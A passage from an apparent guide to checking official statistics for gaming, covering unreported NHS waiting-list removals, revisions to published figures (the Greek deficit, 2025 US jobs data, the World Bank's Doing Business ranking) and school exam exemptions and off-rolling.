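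A better test would add together assaults with a dangerous weapon and firearm endangerment for each month before and after the new offence became available. If the published assault count fell while the combined count stayed level, the drop came from the choice of category. But the combined count may also include shots fired into the air that police would never have called an assault. Someone would have to read the officers' accounts of a sample of cases to sort these out, and where the system failed to log a change, the account may not be the original.

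## Accounting for cases removed from the record: hospital waiting lists in England

Because the police system in Washington did not consistently log changes, an investigator there cannot list every moved or deleted record. But if a monitored body publishes how many cases it opened, closed and still has open, anyone can work out how many are missing, much as they would check a bank statement. Last month's open cases plus new cases minus closed cases should equal this month's open cases. If the published figure is lower, some cases have left the record some other way.

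England's waiting list for planned hospital care is a good case for this check because NHS England, which runs the health service, publishes all the necessary numbers every month. Ministers cite the size of the list as evidence of progress.

The list counts pathways rather than people. A pathway begins, and its clock starts, when a patient is referred to a consultant-led service. A patient waiting for both a knee operation and an eye clinic is on two pathways. According to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026), 7.3 million pathways were open at the end of June 2026, belonging to about 6.2 million patients.

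The waiting-time clock stops when treatment starts. It also stops when a patient declines treatment or dies, when a doctor decides against treatment, or when the patient or doctor chooses to monitor the condition instead. NHS England counts all of these as completed pathways. It publishes one total for treatment that involved admission to hospital and another for everything else, so the second total combines outpatient treatment with cases closed without treatment.

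### The stock-and-flow check

Unreported removals are the gap between the list one would expect from the reported flows and the list that hospitals actually report:

unreported removals = opening list + new pathways − completed pathways − closing list

NHS England reports the flows into and out of the waiting list for June 2026. *The Week in Numbers to August 22nd* (2026), a Trust the Evidence blog post, reports how much the list fell from May to June.

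| Item | Pathways |
|---|---|
| New pathways | 1,968,600 |
| Completed with admission to hospital | 324,247 |
| Completed in other ways | 1,332,290 |
| Expected change in the list | +312,063 |
| Reported change in the list | −6,093 |
| Unreported removals | 318,156 |

The reported flows alone would have made the list grow by 312,063 pathways. It shrank slightly instead, so 318,156 pathways must have left without being counted in those flows. These made up 16 per cent of all the pathways that left the list in June.

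An error in any of the four inputs affects the result. Two hospital trusts, in Sheffield and in Torbay and South Devon, sent no data for June, so NHS England used estimates. These add about 37,700 new pathways and 30,100 completed ones, but the estimate for each trust's waiting list is based on the last one it submitted, so it stays the same. The calculation therefore counts the difference, about 7,600 pathways, as unreported removals, although it results only from the estimation method.

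The 318,000 is also a net figure. The calculation would give the same result if hospitals had removed 330,000 pathways from the list without reporting them and put 12,000 back without recording new starts.

### How a pathway leaves unreported

Much of the gap can come from late paperwork. NHS England's explainer *Derived unreported removals* says that hospitals must submit each month's data by the 13th working day after the month ends, and may include only completions that happened in that month. If a patient has a minor operation on 28 May and a clerk closes the pathway on 10 July, the hospital has missed the May deadline and cannot count the operation among its June completions. The patient drops off the June list without a reported completion, though the hospital may add the operation to the May figure in a later revision.

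Other removals have no completion to report. If a patient misses the first appointment, or a family doctor refers someone to a hospital that does not perform the procedure, the hospital can cancel the clock as if it had never started. If the hospital has already reported the start, the pathway disappears without a matching completion. Deleting a duplicate has the same effect. So does a transfer between hospitals, but only in each hospital's figures, because the losses and gains should cancel out nationally. The check is therefore less reliable for a single hospital than for the country.

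Changing the recording rule can also produce unreported removals. In February 2024 NHS England told hospitals to stop counting community services, mainly for children, in these figures. About 36,000 pathways left the list that month, and most of another 7,000 left the month after, although nobody had completed or cancelled them. The change also removed about 4,400 waits of more than a year.

Validation means reviewing a waiting list to find entries that should not be on it. *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (Watson and Fisher, 2025), an analysis for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, describes three forms. Technical validation looks for errors and duplicates, administrative validation checks whether patients still need treatment, and clinical validation looks for patients who have recovered or need a different service.

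Validation overlaps with unreported removals but is not the same thing. If a hospital closes a pathway through validation before the monthly deadline, it can report the pathway as completed, and the stock-and-flow check will not detect it. A minister overlooked this distinction in June 2026 when she told the House of Commons that more than 85 per cent of removals resulted from patient care and roughly 15 per cent from validation. The 85 per cent is the share that hospitals reported as completed, which includes patients who declined treatment or died. The other removals were unreported, and they include operations recorded late.

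### Paying hospitals to review their lists

The minister's answer appears in an annex to a letter of complaint that Stuart Andrew, the Conservative health spokesman, sent to the statistics regulator (Andrew, 2026). The annex also contains ministers' disclosures about payments for validation. A validation "sprint" ran from April to June 2025, and over the whole of 2025–26 NHS England paid £32.535 million to the regional boards that commission hospital care. Hospitals received £33 for each clock stop above an agreed baseline.

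Dividing the total by £33 gives about 986,000, which is not the number of patients whom validation removed. A hospital with a baseline of 10,000 clock stops would earn £13,200 for reporting 10,400. The ministers' answer does not make clear whether the baseline covers clock stops of every kind. If it does, the extra 400 may include patients whom the hospital treated, and another hospital with the same baseline would earn nothing if it closed 500 pathways through validation but treated 500 fewer patients. The 986,000 would also be pathways, and there are more pathways than patients.

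LBC, a British radio station, nevertheless reported that hospitals receive £33 for every patient they take off the list in this way. The only official estimate of the sprint's effect is about 250,000 more removals than in the same weeks a year earlier. The health department says it does not hold the number of pathways that validation removed, and it made no estimate of the return on the money.

The ministers mention no matching payment in their answers for finding patients wrongly missing from the list, though such patients may well exist. Watson and Fisher explain that some referrals made through the NHS booking system wait on a separate list because no appointment is available, and drop off it automatically after 180 days without action. Hospitals are supposed to include these referrals in the national figures but do not always do so. A hospital that reviews only the entries it might close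 can shorten its list with accurate corrections, like the police force that looked for duplicates only among its unsolved burglaries.

Hospitals may also close some cases wrongly. HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, reported concerns before the scheme began that it could be "wide open to gaming". The official guidance requires a clinician's agreement before a hospital returns a patient to the referring doctor, and a letter to both the patient and the family doctor. Ministers described these safeguards to Parliament but gave no figures on how often hospitals follow them.

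### Above one average and below another

Between April and November 2025, 14,460,885 pathways left the list. Of these, 2,069,189 (14.3 per cent, or about 258,600 a month) were unreported removals. Whether that is high depends on the period used for comparison.

| Comparison period | Monthly average | April to November 2025, per month | Over the eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2025 | 244,578 | 14,100 more | 113,000 more |
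| October 2015 to the pandemic | 281,000 | 22,400 fewer | 179,000 fewer |

Removals at a steady rate cannot explain why the list stopped growing, so the recent period is the better comparison for that question. The period before the pandemic is more useful for judging whether hospitals are removing an abnormal number of pathways. By that standard they are not, especially as the list was shorter then and had fewer entries to remove.

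Neither comparison is exact. The recent average includes the 43,000 community pathways, and without them it would be about 242,800. It also covers two full years, while the April to November period leaves out the winter. Measuring unreported removals as a share of all removals reduces the effect of seasons and working days. They averaged 17 per cent of the total before the pandemic and 14 per cent since 2021, so on this measure the 14.3 per cent for 2025 was ordinary.

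Individual months can also differ from the average. In June 2026 there were 318,156 unreported removals, well above both monthly averages, but they made up 16 per cent of all removals, still below the share before the pandemic.

### Did treatment shorten the list?

Watson and Fisher argue that the care hospitals report cannot explain the fall in the waiting list. In May 2025 hospitals completed 86 pathways for every 100 new ones, which should have lengthened the list, but it was 29,814 shorter than in April. Wes Streeting, then Health Secretary, credited the fall to government action and the work of NHS staff. Watson and Fisher point out that unreported removals account for the difference, and that the public data do not show what those removals were.

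Watson and Fisher's arithmetic is correct, but new pathways outnumbered completed ones in earlier years too, when the list was growing. They also note that unreported removals have repeatedly exceeded the monthly surplus of new pathways over completed ones. By the formula, this is true in every month when the list falls, whatever the reason, so it doesn't explain the fall.

The explanation for a waiting list's change of direction depends on which flows changed. Suppose that for every 100 new pathways, hospitals used to complete 84 and another 14 left the list unreported, so the list grew by 2. If hospitals now complete 86 and 15 leave unreported, the list shrinks by 1. The rise in completions accounts for two-thirds of that change and the rise in unreported removals for one-third, even though hospitals still complete fewer pathways than they add. Watson and Fisher accept that a narrower gap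 between new and completed pathways helped to flatten the list.

The King's Fund, another health think tank, makes the stronger claim that an increase in unreported removals caused the fall between September 2024 and May 2025. This claim at least concerns a change in the relevant flow, but it does not seem to explain every fall. The list shrank by 87,000 pathways in November 2025, yet unreported removals were not particularly high that month, according to Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, a post on a blog that analyses waiting lists. The post adds that the data are too poor for a firm conclusion.

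NHS England answers the criticism by checking what happened to the patients. It has a second, weekly data set with a record for each pathway, which lets it identify pathways that disappear without being reported as completed. It linked these pathways to hospital records of outpatient visits and admissions, and compared them with the pathways that hospitals did report as completed.

| In 2025 | Unreported removals | Reported completions |
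|---|---|---|
| Some outpatient or inpatient care | at least 73% | at least 87% |
| Some care after the pathway closed | 32% | 36% |
| Treatment started, where the reason is known | 49% | 50% |
| Decision not to treat, where the reason is known | 23% | 29% |
| Missed first appointment, where the reason is known | 11% | 1% |

NHS England concludes that the two groups are very similar. If so, hospitals treated more people than the completion figures show, and part of the fall that critics attribute to list-cleaning came from treatment recorded late. The 73 per cent is a minimum, since NHS England could not link all care to a pathway and left out scans and other diagnostic tests.

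But care is a much looser standard than treatment. A patient who saw a consultant once and then dropped off the list before the operation would count towards the 73 per cent. The reasons for removal are more informative, but NHS England had them for only 113,000 unreported removals. A rate of 258,600 a month would give about 3.1 million a year, so fewer than 4 per cent had a recorded reason. Hospitals had entered a valid code in these cases, which may not represent the rest. Nuffield Trust's *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS ‘sprint’* calls the breakdown a snapshot of some patients, but also a step towards transparency.

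The dispute over unreported removals may be too narrow, judging by the same percentages. If they hold for April to November 2025, up to 27 per cent (about 560,000) of the 2.07 million unreported removals involved no care that NHS England could trace. The share was lower among the 12.39 million reported completions, at most 13 per cent, but that is up to about 1.6 million pathways. Many of those patients will have declined treatment or no longer needed it, but anyone looking for people who left the list without care would still have to examine the reported completions too.

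In the year to June 2026, the number of completions without admission per working day rose by 4.1 per cent, while completions with admission fell by 2.4 per cent. The rise could reflect more outpatient treatment or more closures without treatment, and the monthly figures do not separate the two.

Neither side can say how many patients hospitals wrongly removed. Watson and Fisher use national totals, which contain no information about individual patients. NHS England's linked records show whether a patient received care, but not whether that patient still needed more. A patient with no recorded care may have been treated privately, moved abroad, or still be waiting for a letter. NHS England takes care recorded after a pathway closed as a sign, in many cases, that treatment had started and continued, but some of these patients could have been referred again after a mistaken removal.

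### The complaint to the regulator

Andrew's annex lists 26 attempts by members of three parties to get information about removals between September 2025 and June 2026. He counts four as fully answered, 14 as partly answered and eight as having no substantive answer. As an opposition politician he has an interest in that tally, but the annex sets out what each member asked and what ministers replied. One member asked how the figures would show a patient who had waited a year, gone through repeated validation and still needed treatment, but she did not get a clear answer. If such a patient were given a new clock, the recorded wait would look shorter as well.

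The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026), the watchdog for official statistics, largely agreed with Andrew about the gaps, replying that the published figures "only partially meet" the need for this information. The figures do not clearly separate treated patients from those removed without treatment, and they do not identify people who later rejoined the list. The regulator wants NHS England and the health department to publish more about why pathways end.

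The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026), a review completed in March, concluded that the statistics still met the regulator's code of practice. It did not find that anyone had manipulated the list. It made five recommendations, one of which was to analyse why pathways close and set out how to reduce unreported removals. NHS England has since published its explainer and added unreported removals to its national series.

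NHS England also promised a fuller study of the reasons for unreported removals. Its page of planned developments, *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, describes this "analytical deep dive" alongside nine weeks of work with hospitals on their data in summer and autumn 2026. It does not appear to have published the results by mid-November.

### The March target and the rise that followed

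The official standard requires 92 per cent of pathways on the list to have been open for no more than 18 weeks. The NHS last met it in 2016, and the government has promised to meet it again by 2029, with an interim target of 65 per cent for March 2026. The share rose from 62.6 per cent in February to 65.3 per cent in March. HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* (2026) reports that experts attributed most of the rise to a record number of unreported removals.

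Removals can raise the share of pathways within 18 weeks without anyone being treated sooner, because the target is a ratio. If 62.6 per cent of pathways are within 18 weeks, removing about four of the longer waits from every 100 pathways raises the share to 65.3 per cent. On the national list, that would mean removing about 300,000 pathways. The actual removals will have included some shorter waits, and removing those raises the share less or even lowers it.

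The charity Patient Safety Learning (2026), summarising HSJ's analysis, reports that 21 hospital trusts made their entire improvement for the year in March 2026, after their performance had fallen between April 2025 and February 2026.

The list then started to grow again. It rose in April, according to Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026), fell slightly in June, and rose in each of the next three months. LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels* (2026) gives 7.33 million pathways for July and 7.37 million for August. COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026) gives 7.38 million for the end of September, about 270,000 more than six months earlier. Most of the improvement in the 18-week share lasted, however. The share slipped to 65.0 per cent in April, but NHS England's *NHS elective performance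 at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026) puts it at almost 66 per cent for September.

Part of the growth was seasonal. Findlay (2025), in *Waiting list grows for third consecutive month*, estimated that a list with no underlying trend would typically grow by about 170,000 between January and August, then shrink by the following January. The list grew by about 260,000 from March to August 2026, so seasonality does not seem to explain all of the growth. NHS England reports a record number of referrals onto the list in September. Hospitals may also have closed cases in March that they would otherwise have closed over the following months, or removed people who still needed treatment and later came back.

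To test the last explanation, someone would have to count how many of the patients removed in March had rejoined the list by September. NHS England could probably do this, because its weekly data include the NHS number that identifies each patient.

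## Comparing successive versions of a published figure

NHS England could examine the records behind its totals because it holds one for each pathway. Outsiders often have only the totals. But statistical offices revise growth rates and deficits after publishing them, and AI developers sometimes do the same with test scores, so anyone who kept the earlier versions can compare them with the later ones.

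The investigator needs a grid of the published figures, with one row for each period measured and one column for each publication date. Each row shows how the figure for one period changed. Comparisons between periods should stay within one column, because a first estimate for this year and a much-revised figure for last year may rest on different sources. The investigator also has to set aside revisions caused by a new recording rule.

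Over many periods, the revisions should average about zero. The first estimate should not predict the revision, since anyone who could predict it could have made a better first estimate. The direction and timing of revisions also should not depend on an election, a deadline or a threshold that matters to the monitored body. If a government made its figures look too good before elections and too bad at other times, its revisions could still average zero, so the investigator should examine revisions to pre-election figures separately from the rest.

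### News and noise

A first estimate may be a sensible forecast from incomplete data or a poor measurement. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) calls a revision news if it adds information that was not available earlier, and noise if it removes a measurement error. The table shows estimates of economic growth, in per cent, from three invented statistical offices.

| Quarter | Office A, first | Office A, final | Office B, first | Office B, final | Office C, first | Office C, final |
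|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Every revision is exactly one point, so the offices can't be told apart by the size of their revisions. Office A's revisions are news, because after a first estimate of 3 the final figure is as likely to be 2 as 4, and nobody could have improved on 3. Office B's revisions are noise. It revises its highest estimate down and its lowest up, so a user could improve on its first estimates by moving each one halfway towards the average of 2, which turns 4 into 3 and 0 into 1.

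The spread of the figures also depends on whether revisions are news or noise. The revision *R* is the final figure *F* minus the first estimate *P*. If revisions are news, *R* is uncorrelated with *P*, so the variance of *F* equals the variance of *P* plus that of *R*. For office A, this is 2 = 1 + 1. If revisions are noise, *R* is uncorrelated with *F*, so the first estimates vary more than the final figures, as at office B.

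Office C revises every estimate down by a point. That is a reason to investigate, but the cause may be innocent. For example, failing firms may be slow to return the office's forms.

Mankiw and Shapiro applied these tests to American gross national product from late 1975 to the end of 1982. Revisions to real annualised growth between the estimate published 15 days after a quarter and the final one were large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If the first estimate showed no growth, the final figure still had an 18 per cent chance of exceeding 2 per cent. *The Nature of GNP Revisions* puts the average size of these revisions at 1.6 points for 1974 to 1984, when growth averaged 2.9 per cent.

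Yet the revisions had no significant correlation with the estimates they replaced, and growth rates became more variable with each revision, as at office A. Interest rates and share prices did not predict the revisions either. The small revision between the 45-day and 75-day estimates was predictable, but Mankiw and Shapiro thought this might be a statistical accident. They concluded that the latest estimate was generally the best available forecast of the final one.

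They also warned that their sample was small. With 29 quarters and a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the average revision is uncertain by about 0.8 points either way (2 × 2.2/√29), so they could have missed a modest bias. Still, the office that made these revisions seems to have used its data well, so a large revision alone is not evidence of manipulation. A body that never corrects a false figure has no revisions at all, so a small revision is not evidence of honesty either.

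### The Greek deficit

European Union rules require member states to keep the government deficit, the excess of spending over revenue, within 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Governments report their deficits twice a year to Eurostat, the European Commission's statistical office. In March 2004 Greece reported a deficit of 1.7 per cent for 2003. In September it raised the figure to 4.6 per cent after questions from Eurostat and an audit ordered by a new government.

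Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004) attributes 0.9 points of the change to lower tax revenue, 0.7 to unrecorded military spending and 0.6 to an overstated surplus in the social security funds. Another 0.6 points came from EU payments, a payment from the postal savings bank and unrecorded interest.

Eurostat and the Greek authorities also revised the deficit figures for earlier years. Greece had reported a deficit below 3 per cent for every year from 1998 to 2003, but the revised figures were all above 3 per cent. The 1999 figure rose from 1.8 to 3.4 per cent. *The Greek data crises* notes that a May 2000 report on whether Greece was ready for the euro had put the 1999 deficit at 1.6 per cent.

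The figures for the next five years moved the same way. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) lists the successive versions, which the following table condenses.

| Deficit for | First report, in spring | Second report, that autumn | Latest figure by October 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6.1% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| 2005 | 4.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 2006 | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
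| 2007 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| 2008 | 5.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

All five deficits were first reported too low, by 1.2 percentage points on average. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all five going up would be 1 in 32. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because one fault, such as missing hospital debts, can affect several years. The deficits for 2006 and 2007 were also first reported as just below the 3 per cent limit.

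A revision to the GDP estimate can hide part of such a pattern. In October 2007 Greece's reported debt for 2004 fell from 108.5 to 98.6 per cent of GDP, mainly because it had raised its estimate of GDP. The same revision lowered the deficit ratios, so the table understates how much the deficits rose in euros.

On 2 October 2009, two days before a general election, Greece raised its reported 2008 deficit from 5.0 to 5.6 per cent of GDP. The government lost, and on 21 October its successor reported 7.7 per cent. The European Commission examined each item in the revision.

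| Item | Added to the 2008 deficit, € million | Commission's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital debts | 2,600 | Wrong decision to put 2,500 of this in 2008 |
| State budget, mainly a transfer to a social security fund | 710 | Major doubts about the revision |
| Tax revenue | 650 | Probably an error in estimating two months' taxes |
| Social security and local government | 600 | Greek explanation insufficient |
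| Interest | 450 | Earlier figure deliberately misreported |
| Closed accounts counted as revenue | 300 | Earlier figure deliberately misreported |
| Cancelled financial contracts counted as revenue | 210 | Earlier figure deliberately misreported |
| Other items | 792 | Various |
| Total | 6,312 | |

The three items marked as deliberate misreporting add up to €960 million, or 15 per cent of the revision. The Commission found other deliberate misreporting. In a survey, hospitals had reported about €3.3 billion of unpaid bills for 2005 to 2008, but the statistical service had recorded only about €2.3 billion.

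But the largest item in the upward revision was also doubtful. The finance ministry told the statistical service to add €2.5 billion of hospital debts to 2008, without evidence that they belonged in that year. The head of the service complained to Eurostat of political interference, saying that he had first received figures implying a deficit of 6.7 per cent and was later ordered to send the new ones regardless of his objections. The difference between 6.7 per cent and the revised figure of 7.7 per cent is about the size of the hospital item. A new government gains by adding old debts to its predecessor's last full year, just as an outgoing government gains by hiding a deficit. By November 2010, after a much more thorough review, the 2008 deficit stood at 9.4 per cent.

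The first two figures published for the 2009 deficit, starting with 3.7 per cent, were forecasts, although accounts of the crisis often describe the change from 3.7 to 15.4 per cent as a revision.

| Published | Type of figure | Deficit for 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Government plan | 3.7% |
| October 2009 | Government plan | 12.5% |
| April 2010 | Statistic | 13.6% |
| November 2010 | Statistic | 15.4% |

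Of the total rise of 11.7 points, 8.8 came from a change of forecast, which the Commission attributed to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions. Eurostat does not check planned figures. Another 1.1 points were the difference between the October plan and the first statistic, although the government's own estimate had risen to 12.7 per cent by April, according to ForexLive (2010). Only the last 1.8 points were a revision of a published statistic.

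The revision was larger than expected. In April 2010 Eurostat had warned that its investigations might add 0.3 to 0.5 points to the deficit and 5 to 7 points to the debt. The published debt figure rose by 11.7 points, from 115.1 to 126.8 per cent of GDP, as The New York Times' *Greece Beats Ireland for Worst Deficit in Europe* (2010) reports. One reason was that the new statistics authority had reclassified several large public bodies as part of the government (ELSTAT, 2011).

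### What Eurostat could inspect

Eurostat had been suspicious of these figures for years. From 2004 it visited Greece ten times about them and published five reservations. In spring 2009 it asked about hospital debts, and the Greek authorities sent health ministry documents certifying the amounts. Eurostat then validated the 5.0 per cent deficit.

Eurostat could question the methods behind the figures, but it had no power to audit the accounts. The Commission asked for wider access after the 2004 affair, but in 2005 the member governments granted less than it wanted. Eurostat could make its more thorough visits only in exceptional cases, had to stay within "the purely statistical domain", and dealt with the officials who compiled the report. The rules relied on good faith and made no provision for deliberate misreporting.

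A Greek citizen complained that Eurostat should have caught the errors anyway. In June 2011, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. He considered Eurostat's argument that it lacked audit powers plausible, but left a definitive answer to the courts.

A regulation adopted in July 2010 gave Eurostat access to the accounts of government bodies and the detailed records behind them, which people have called "audit-like powers". It also made officials accountable for the data they report. Eurostat visited Greece several times that year and withdrew its reservation in November, according to the European Commission's *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011). The Commission had conceded in its earlier report that stronger powers would have reduced the risk of false reporting but not eliminated it.

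### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece also replaced its statistical service with a more independent authority, ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund (IMF) economist, took charge in August 2010 and reported the 15.4 per cent figure three months later. Critics accused him of inflating the deficit and so pushing the country deeper into austerity.

The new figure made the government's targets harder to reach, and investingLive reported that it made the planned reduction of the deficit to 8.1 per cent in 2010 unlikely. But it cannot have caused the first international rescue loan, because Greece had already accepted that loan in May. Later versions of the figure still put the 2009 deficit above 15 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was deliberately inflated.

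Investigators opened a criminal case in September 2011, and prosecutors charged Andreas Georgiou in 2013, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case*. In 2019, judges cleared him for the third time of inflating the deficit, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025), an opinion article sympathetic to him.

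He was also charged with breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without the approval of ELSTAT's board. A court acquitted him in 2016, but an appeal court tried him again in 2017 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The international statisticians' association ISI (2025) maintains that he followed the principle of professional independence in the European code of practice. A Greek court also convicted him of "simple slander", which can include true statements that damage someone's reputation. Neither conviction depended on the deficit figures being wrong.

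In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Andreas Georgiou a fair trial on the breach-of-duty charge. Amstat News (2023) reports that the Greek Supreme Court annulled the appeal decision in the slander case in May, and that the government challenged the European court's ruling in June but withdrew the challenge in July. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to reopen the breach-of-duty case, and in September of that year a prosecutor proposed annulling the conviction.

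### American jobs figures in 2025

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figure for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and its figure for June from 147,000 to 14,000. President Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and claimed the numbers were rigged to make him look bad.

The bureau surveys about 120,000 employers and government agencies each month, and many answer late. It revises each month's first employment estimate over the following two months, as more answers arrive and it recalculates the seasonal adjustment. Once a year it corrects the level of employment using unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all jobs.

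The headline number is a small difference between two very large employment totals. The revision removed nine-tenths of the job growth reported for June, but the cuts for both months together came to 258,000 jobs, less than 0.2 per cent of total employment.

The administration produced no evidence that anyone had altered the data. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, pointed to the revisions themselves. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to run the bureau in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and said the commissioner does not see the monthly figures until staff have completed them. In the Greek case, by contrast, the Commission could compare documents. By March 2009, the public debt office had correctly calculated an interest adjustment of €495 million, but the accounting office sent the statisticians a figure of €45 million.

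Trump also accused the bureau of inflating employment before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris. The timing of the revisions counts against this. In August 2024, more than two months before the vote, the bureau announced that its employment figure for that March was probably 818,000 too high.

After McEntarfer left, the bureau revised the 2025 jobs figures down. If she had been pushing them down, the revisions should have raised them. In September, the bureau cut its June figure again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs. That month it also estimated from tax records that employment in March 2025 had been 911,000 lower than reported. The final correction, in February 2026, lowered the March figure by 898,000.

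Two large downward corrections in successive years suggest that the bureau repeatedly overestimated employment, as office C did. A likely cause is its allowance for new and closing firms, which the survey cannot capture promptly. The overestimates made employment look stronger under presidents of both parties, since the first estimates for May and June 2025 were also too high.

### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

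The World Bank's own staff altered figures in its annual *Doing Business* report, whereas in Greece the monitored body supplied the false figures. The report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a firm, and governments cited their positions to attract investors. The Bank suspended the report in August 2020 and published corrected rankings that December.

| Economy | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
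|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which published its findings in September 2021. The firm concluded that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed staff to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase. Staff changed data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

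According to the inquiry, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition so that Jordan would not top the list of most improved economies. Correcting the data moved Saudi Arabia one place in the main ranking, which concealed the more consequential change in the other list. The inquiry found no evidence that the president's office or the Bank's board was involved in the changes to Azerbaijan's data, which had lowered that country's rank.

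Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, rejected the findings about her. The IMF's board reviewed them in October 2021, decided that they did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in office. The World Bank had already abolished the ranking.

An outsider comparing published versions would have had little chance of noticing the change to China's rank at the time. Staff made the change before the 2018 edition came out, so the rank of 85 appeared only in an internal draft. The published rank was 78, the same as the year before.

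## Looking for results and cases that were left out

Omissions are hard to find because outsiders see only the published version, as with the World Bank's ranking of China. A report may leave out cases, such as pupils who did not sit an exam. It may also leave out measures, such as a side effect recorded in a drug trial, or present only the best of several attempts, such as one test run out of ten. Every published figure may be accurate, so the investigator needs outside evidence of what the report should have contained.

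### Cases missing from the denominator

Suppose 60 of a school's 100 pupils would pass an exam. If the school exempts ten who would fail, its pass rate rises from 60 to 66.7 per cent (60 out of 90), even though the pupils have learned no more. An outsider who knows that ten pupils are missing, but not how they would have done, can still calculate that the rate for all 100 is between 60 per cent, if all ten would have failed, and 70 per cent, if all ten would have passed.

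Similar arithmetic shows how much of an improvement exemptions could explain. To raise its pass rate from 60 to 75 per cent just by exempting failing pupils, the school would have to exempt 20 of the 100. If it exempted only five, exemptions could have raised the rate to 63.2 per cent at most (60/95).

From the 1996–97 school year, Florida used a new test to identify weak schools but ignored the scores of pupils with most kinds of disability. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) examined whether schools then classified more pupils as disabled. They followed every pupil from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties, which gave them about 4.3 million yearly records.

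The share of pupils in exempt categories rose from 8.8 per cent in the year before the test to 10.8 per cent in its third year, but it had already been rising, from 7.3 per cent in 1991–92. Figlio and Getzler compared each pupil's classification before and after the test began and estimated an increase of 5.6 percentage points. This headline estimate does not account for the earlier trend. With a common trend included, the estimated increase is 1.0 point for better-off pupils and 4.9 points for those poor enough to qualify for free school lunches.

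The timing of classifications provides a simpler test. Fourth grade was the first in which scores had consequences for the school. Among pupils not yet classified as disabled, the share who entered an exempt category between third and fourth grade rose from 2.7 to 2.9 per cent, and from 3.3 to 3.8 per cent among poorer pupils. No other move between early grades showed a significant change. A general rise in diagnosis would not explain that pattern. The increase is small, but it counts only one year's new entrants, whereas the 5.6 points cover all classified pupils.

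Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, used a sharper test to separate gaming from a general trend. In Texas, a school's rating depended on the pass rate of all its pupils and on separate rates for White, Hispanic, Black and poor pupils. If only the Hispanic pupils were below the required rate, the school gained most by exempting Hispanic pupils. Cullen and Reback compared groups within the same school and year, and found that exemptions rose by 0.6 percentage points more in groups that were holding the rating back. When they also allowed each group in each school its own trend, the difference was 1.7 points overall, 2.3 for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 for Black pupils. On average, 31 per cent of Hispanic pupils and 27 per cent of Black pupils were exempt.

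Exemptions on this scale explain little of the progress Texas reported. Black pupils' average pass rate in mathematics rose from 41 to 73 per cent between 1994 and 1998. If 27 of 100 pupils are exempt and 41 per cent of the rest pass, exempting another 3.9 pupils who would fail raises the pass rate only to about 43 per cent.

Total exemptions in Texas fell after 1995, but special education exemptions rose every year. Much of the fall came from a 1997 change in how the state identified pupils new to a school district, who were also exempt. Until then, a pupil could count as new because a clerk had entered him as Juan Garcia in the autumn and John Garcia in the spring. An investigator has to count missing cases separately by reason, because a fall in the total doesn't show that gaming has stopped.

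Many exemptions are legitimate. Some pupils have disabilities that make the test useless for them, and counting them as failures would penalise the schools that teach them. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 limited exemptions by requiring 95 per cent of pupils in tested grades to take the tests. It also required adequate results from disabled pupils as a group. Figlio and Getzler warned that schools could respond by classifying able pupils with mild dyslexia as disabled.

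### Pupils who leave before the exam

English schools can also improve their results by losing pupils before the national exams at 16. According to FFT Education Datalab, a research group, the published performance tables count pupils on the school's roll in January of Year 11, the exam year, so they leave out a pupil who leaves in December. Removing a pupil without a formal exclusion, mainly for the school's benefit, is called off-rolling.

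Researchers find missing pupils by listing everyone who started secondary school in Year 7, at age 11, and looking for them five years later. The Education Policy Institute's *Unexplained pupil exits* does this with national records and sets aside exits with a visible family reason, such as a change of address. Of the pupils due to finish in 2017, 49,100 (8.1 per cent) had left at least one school without such a reason, compared with 7.2 per cent of those due to finish in 2014 and 7.8 per cent in 2011. Six per cent of schools accounted for 23 per cent of the exits.

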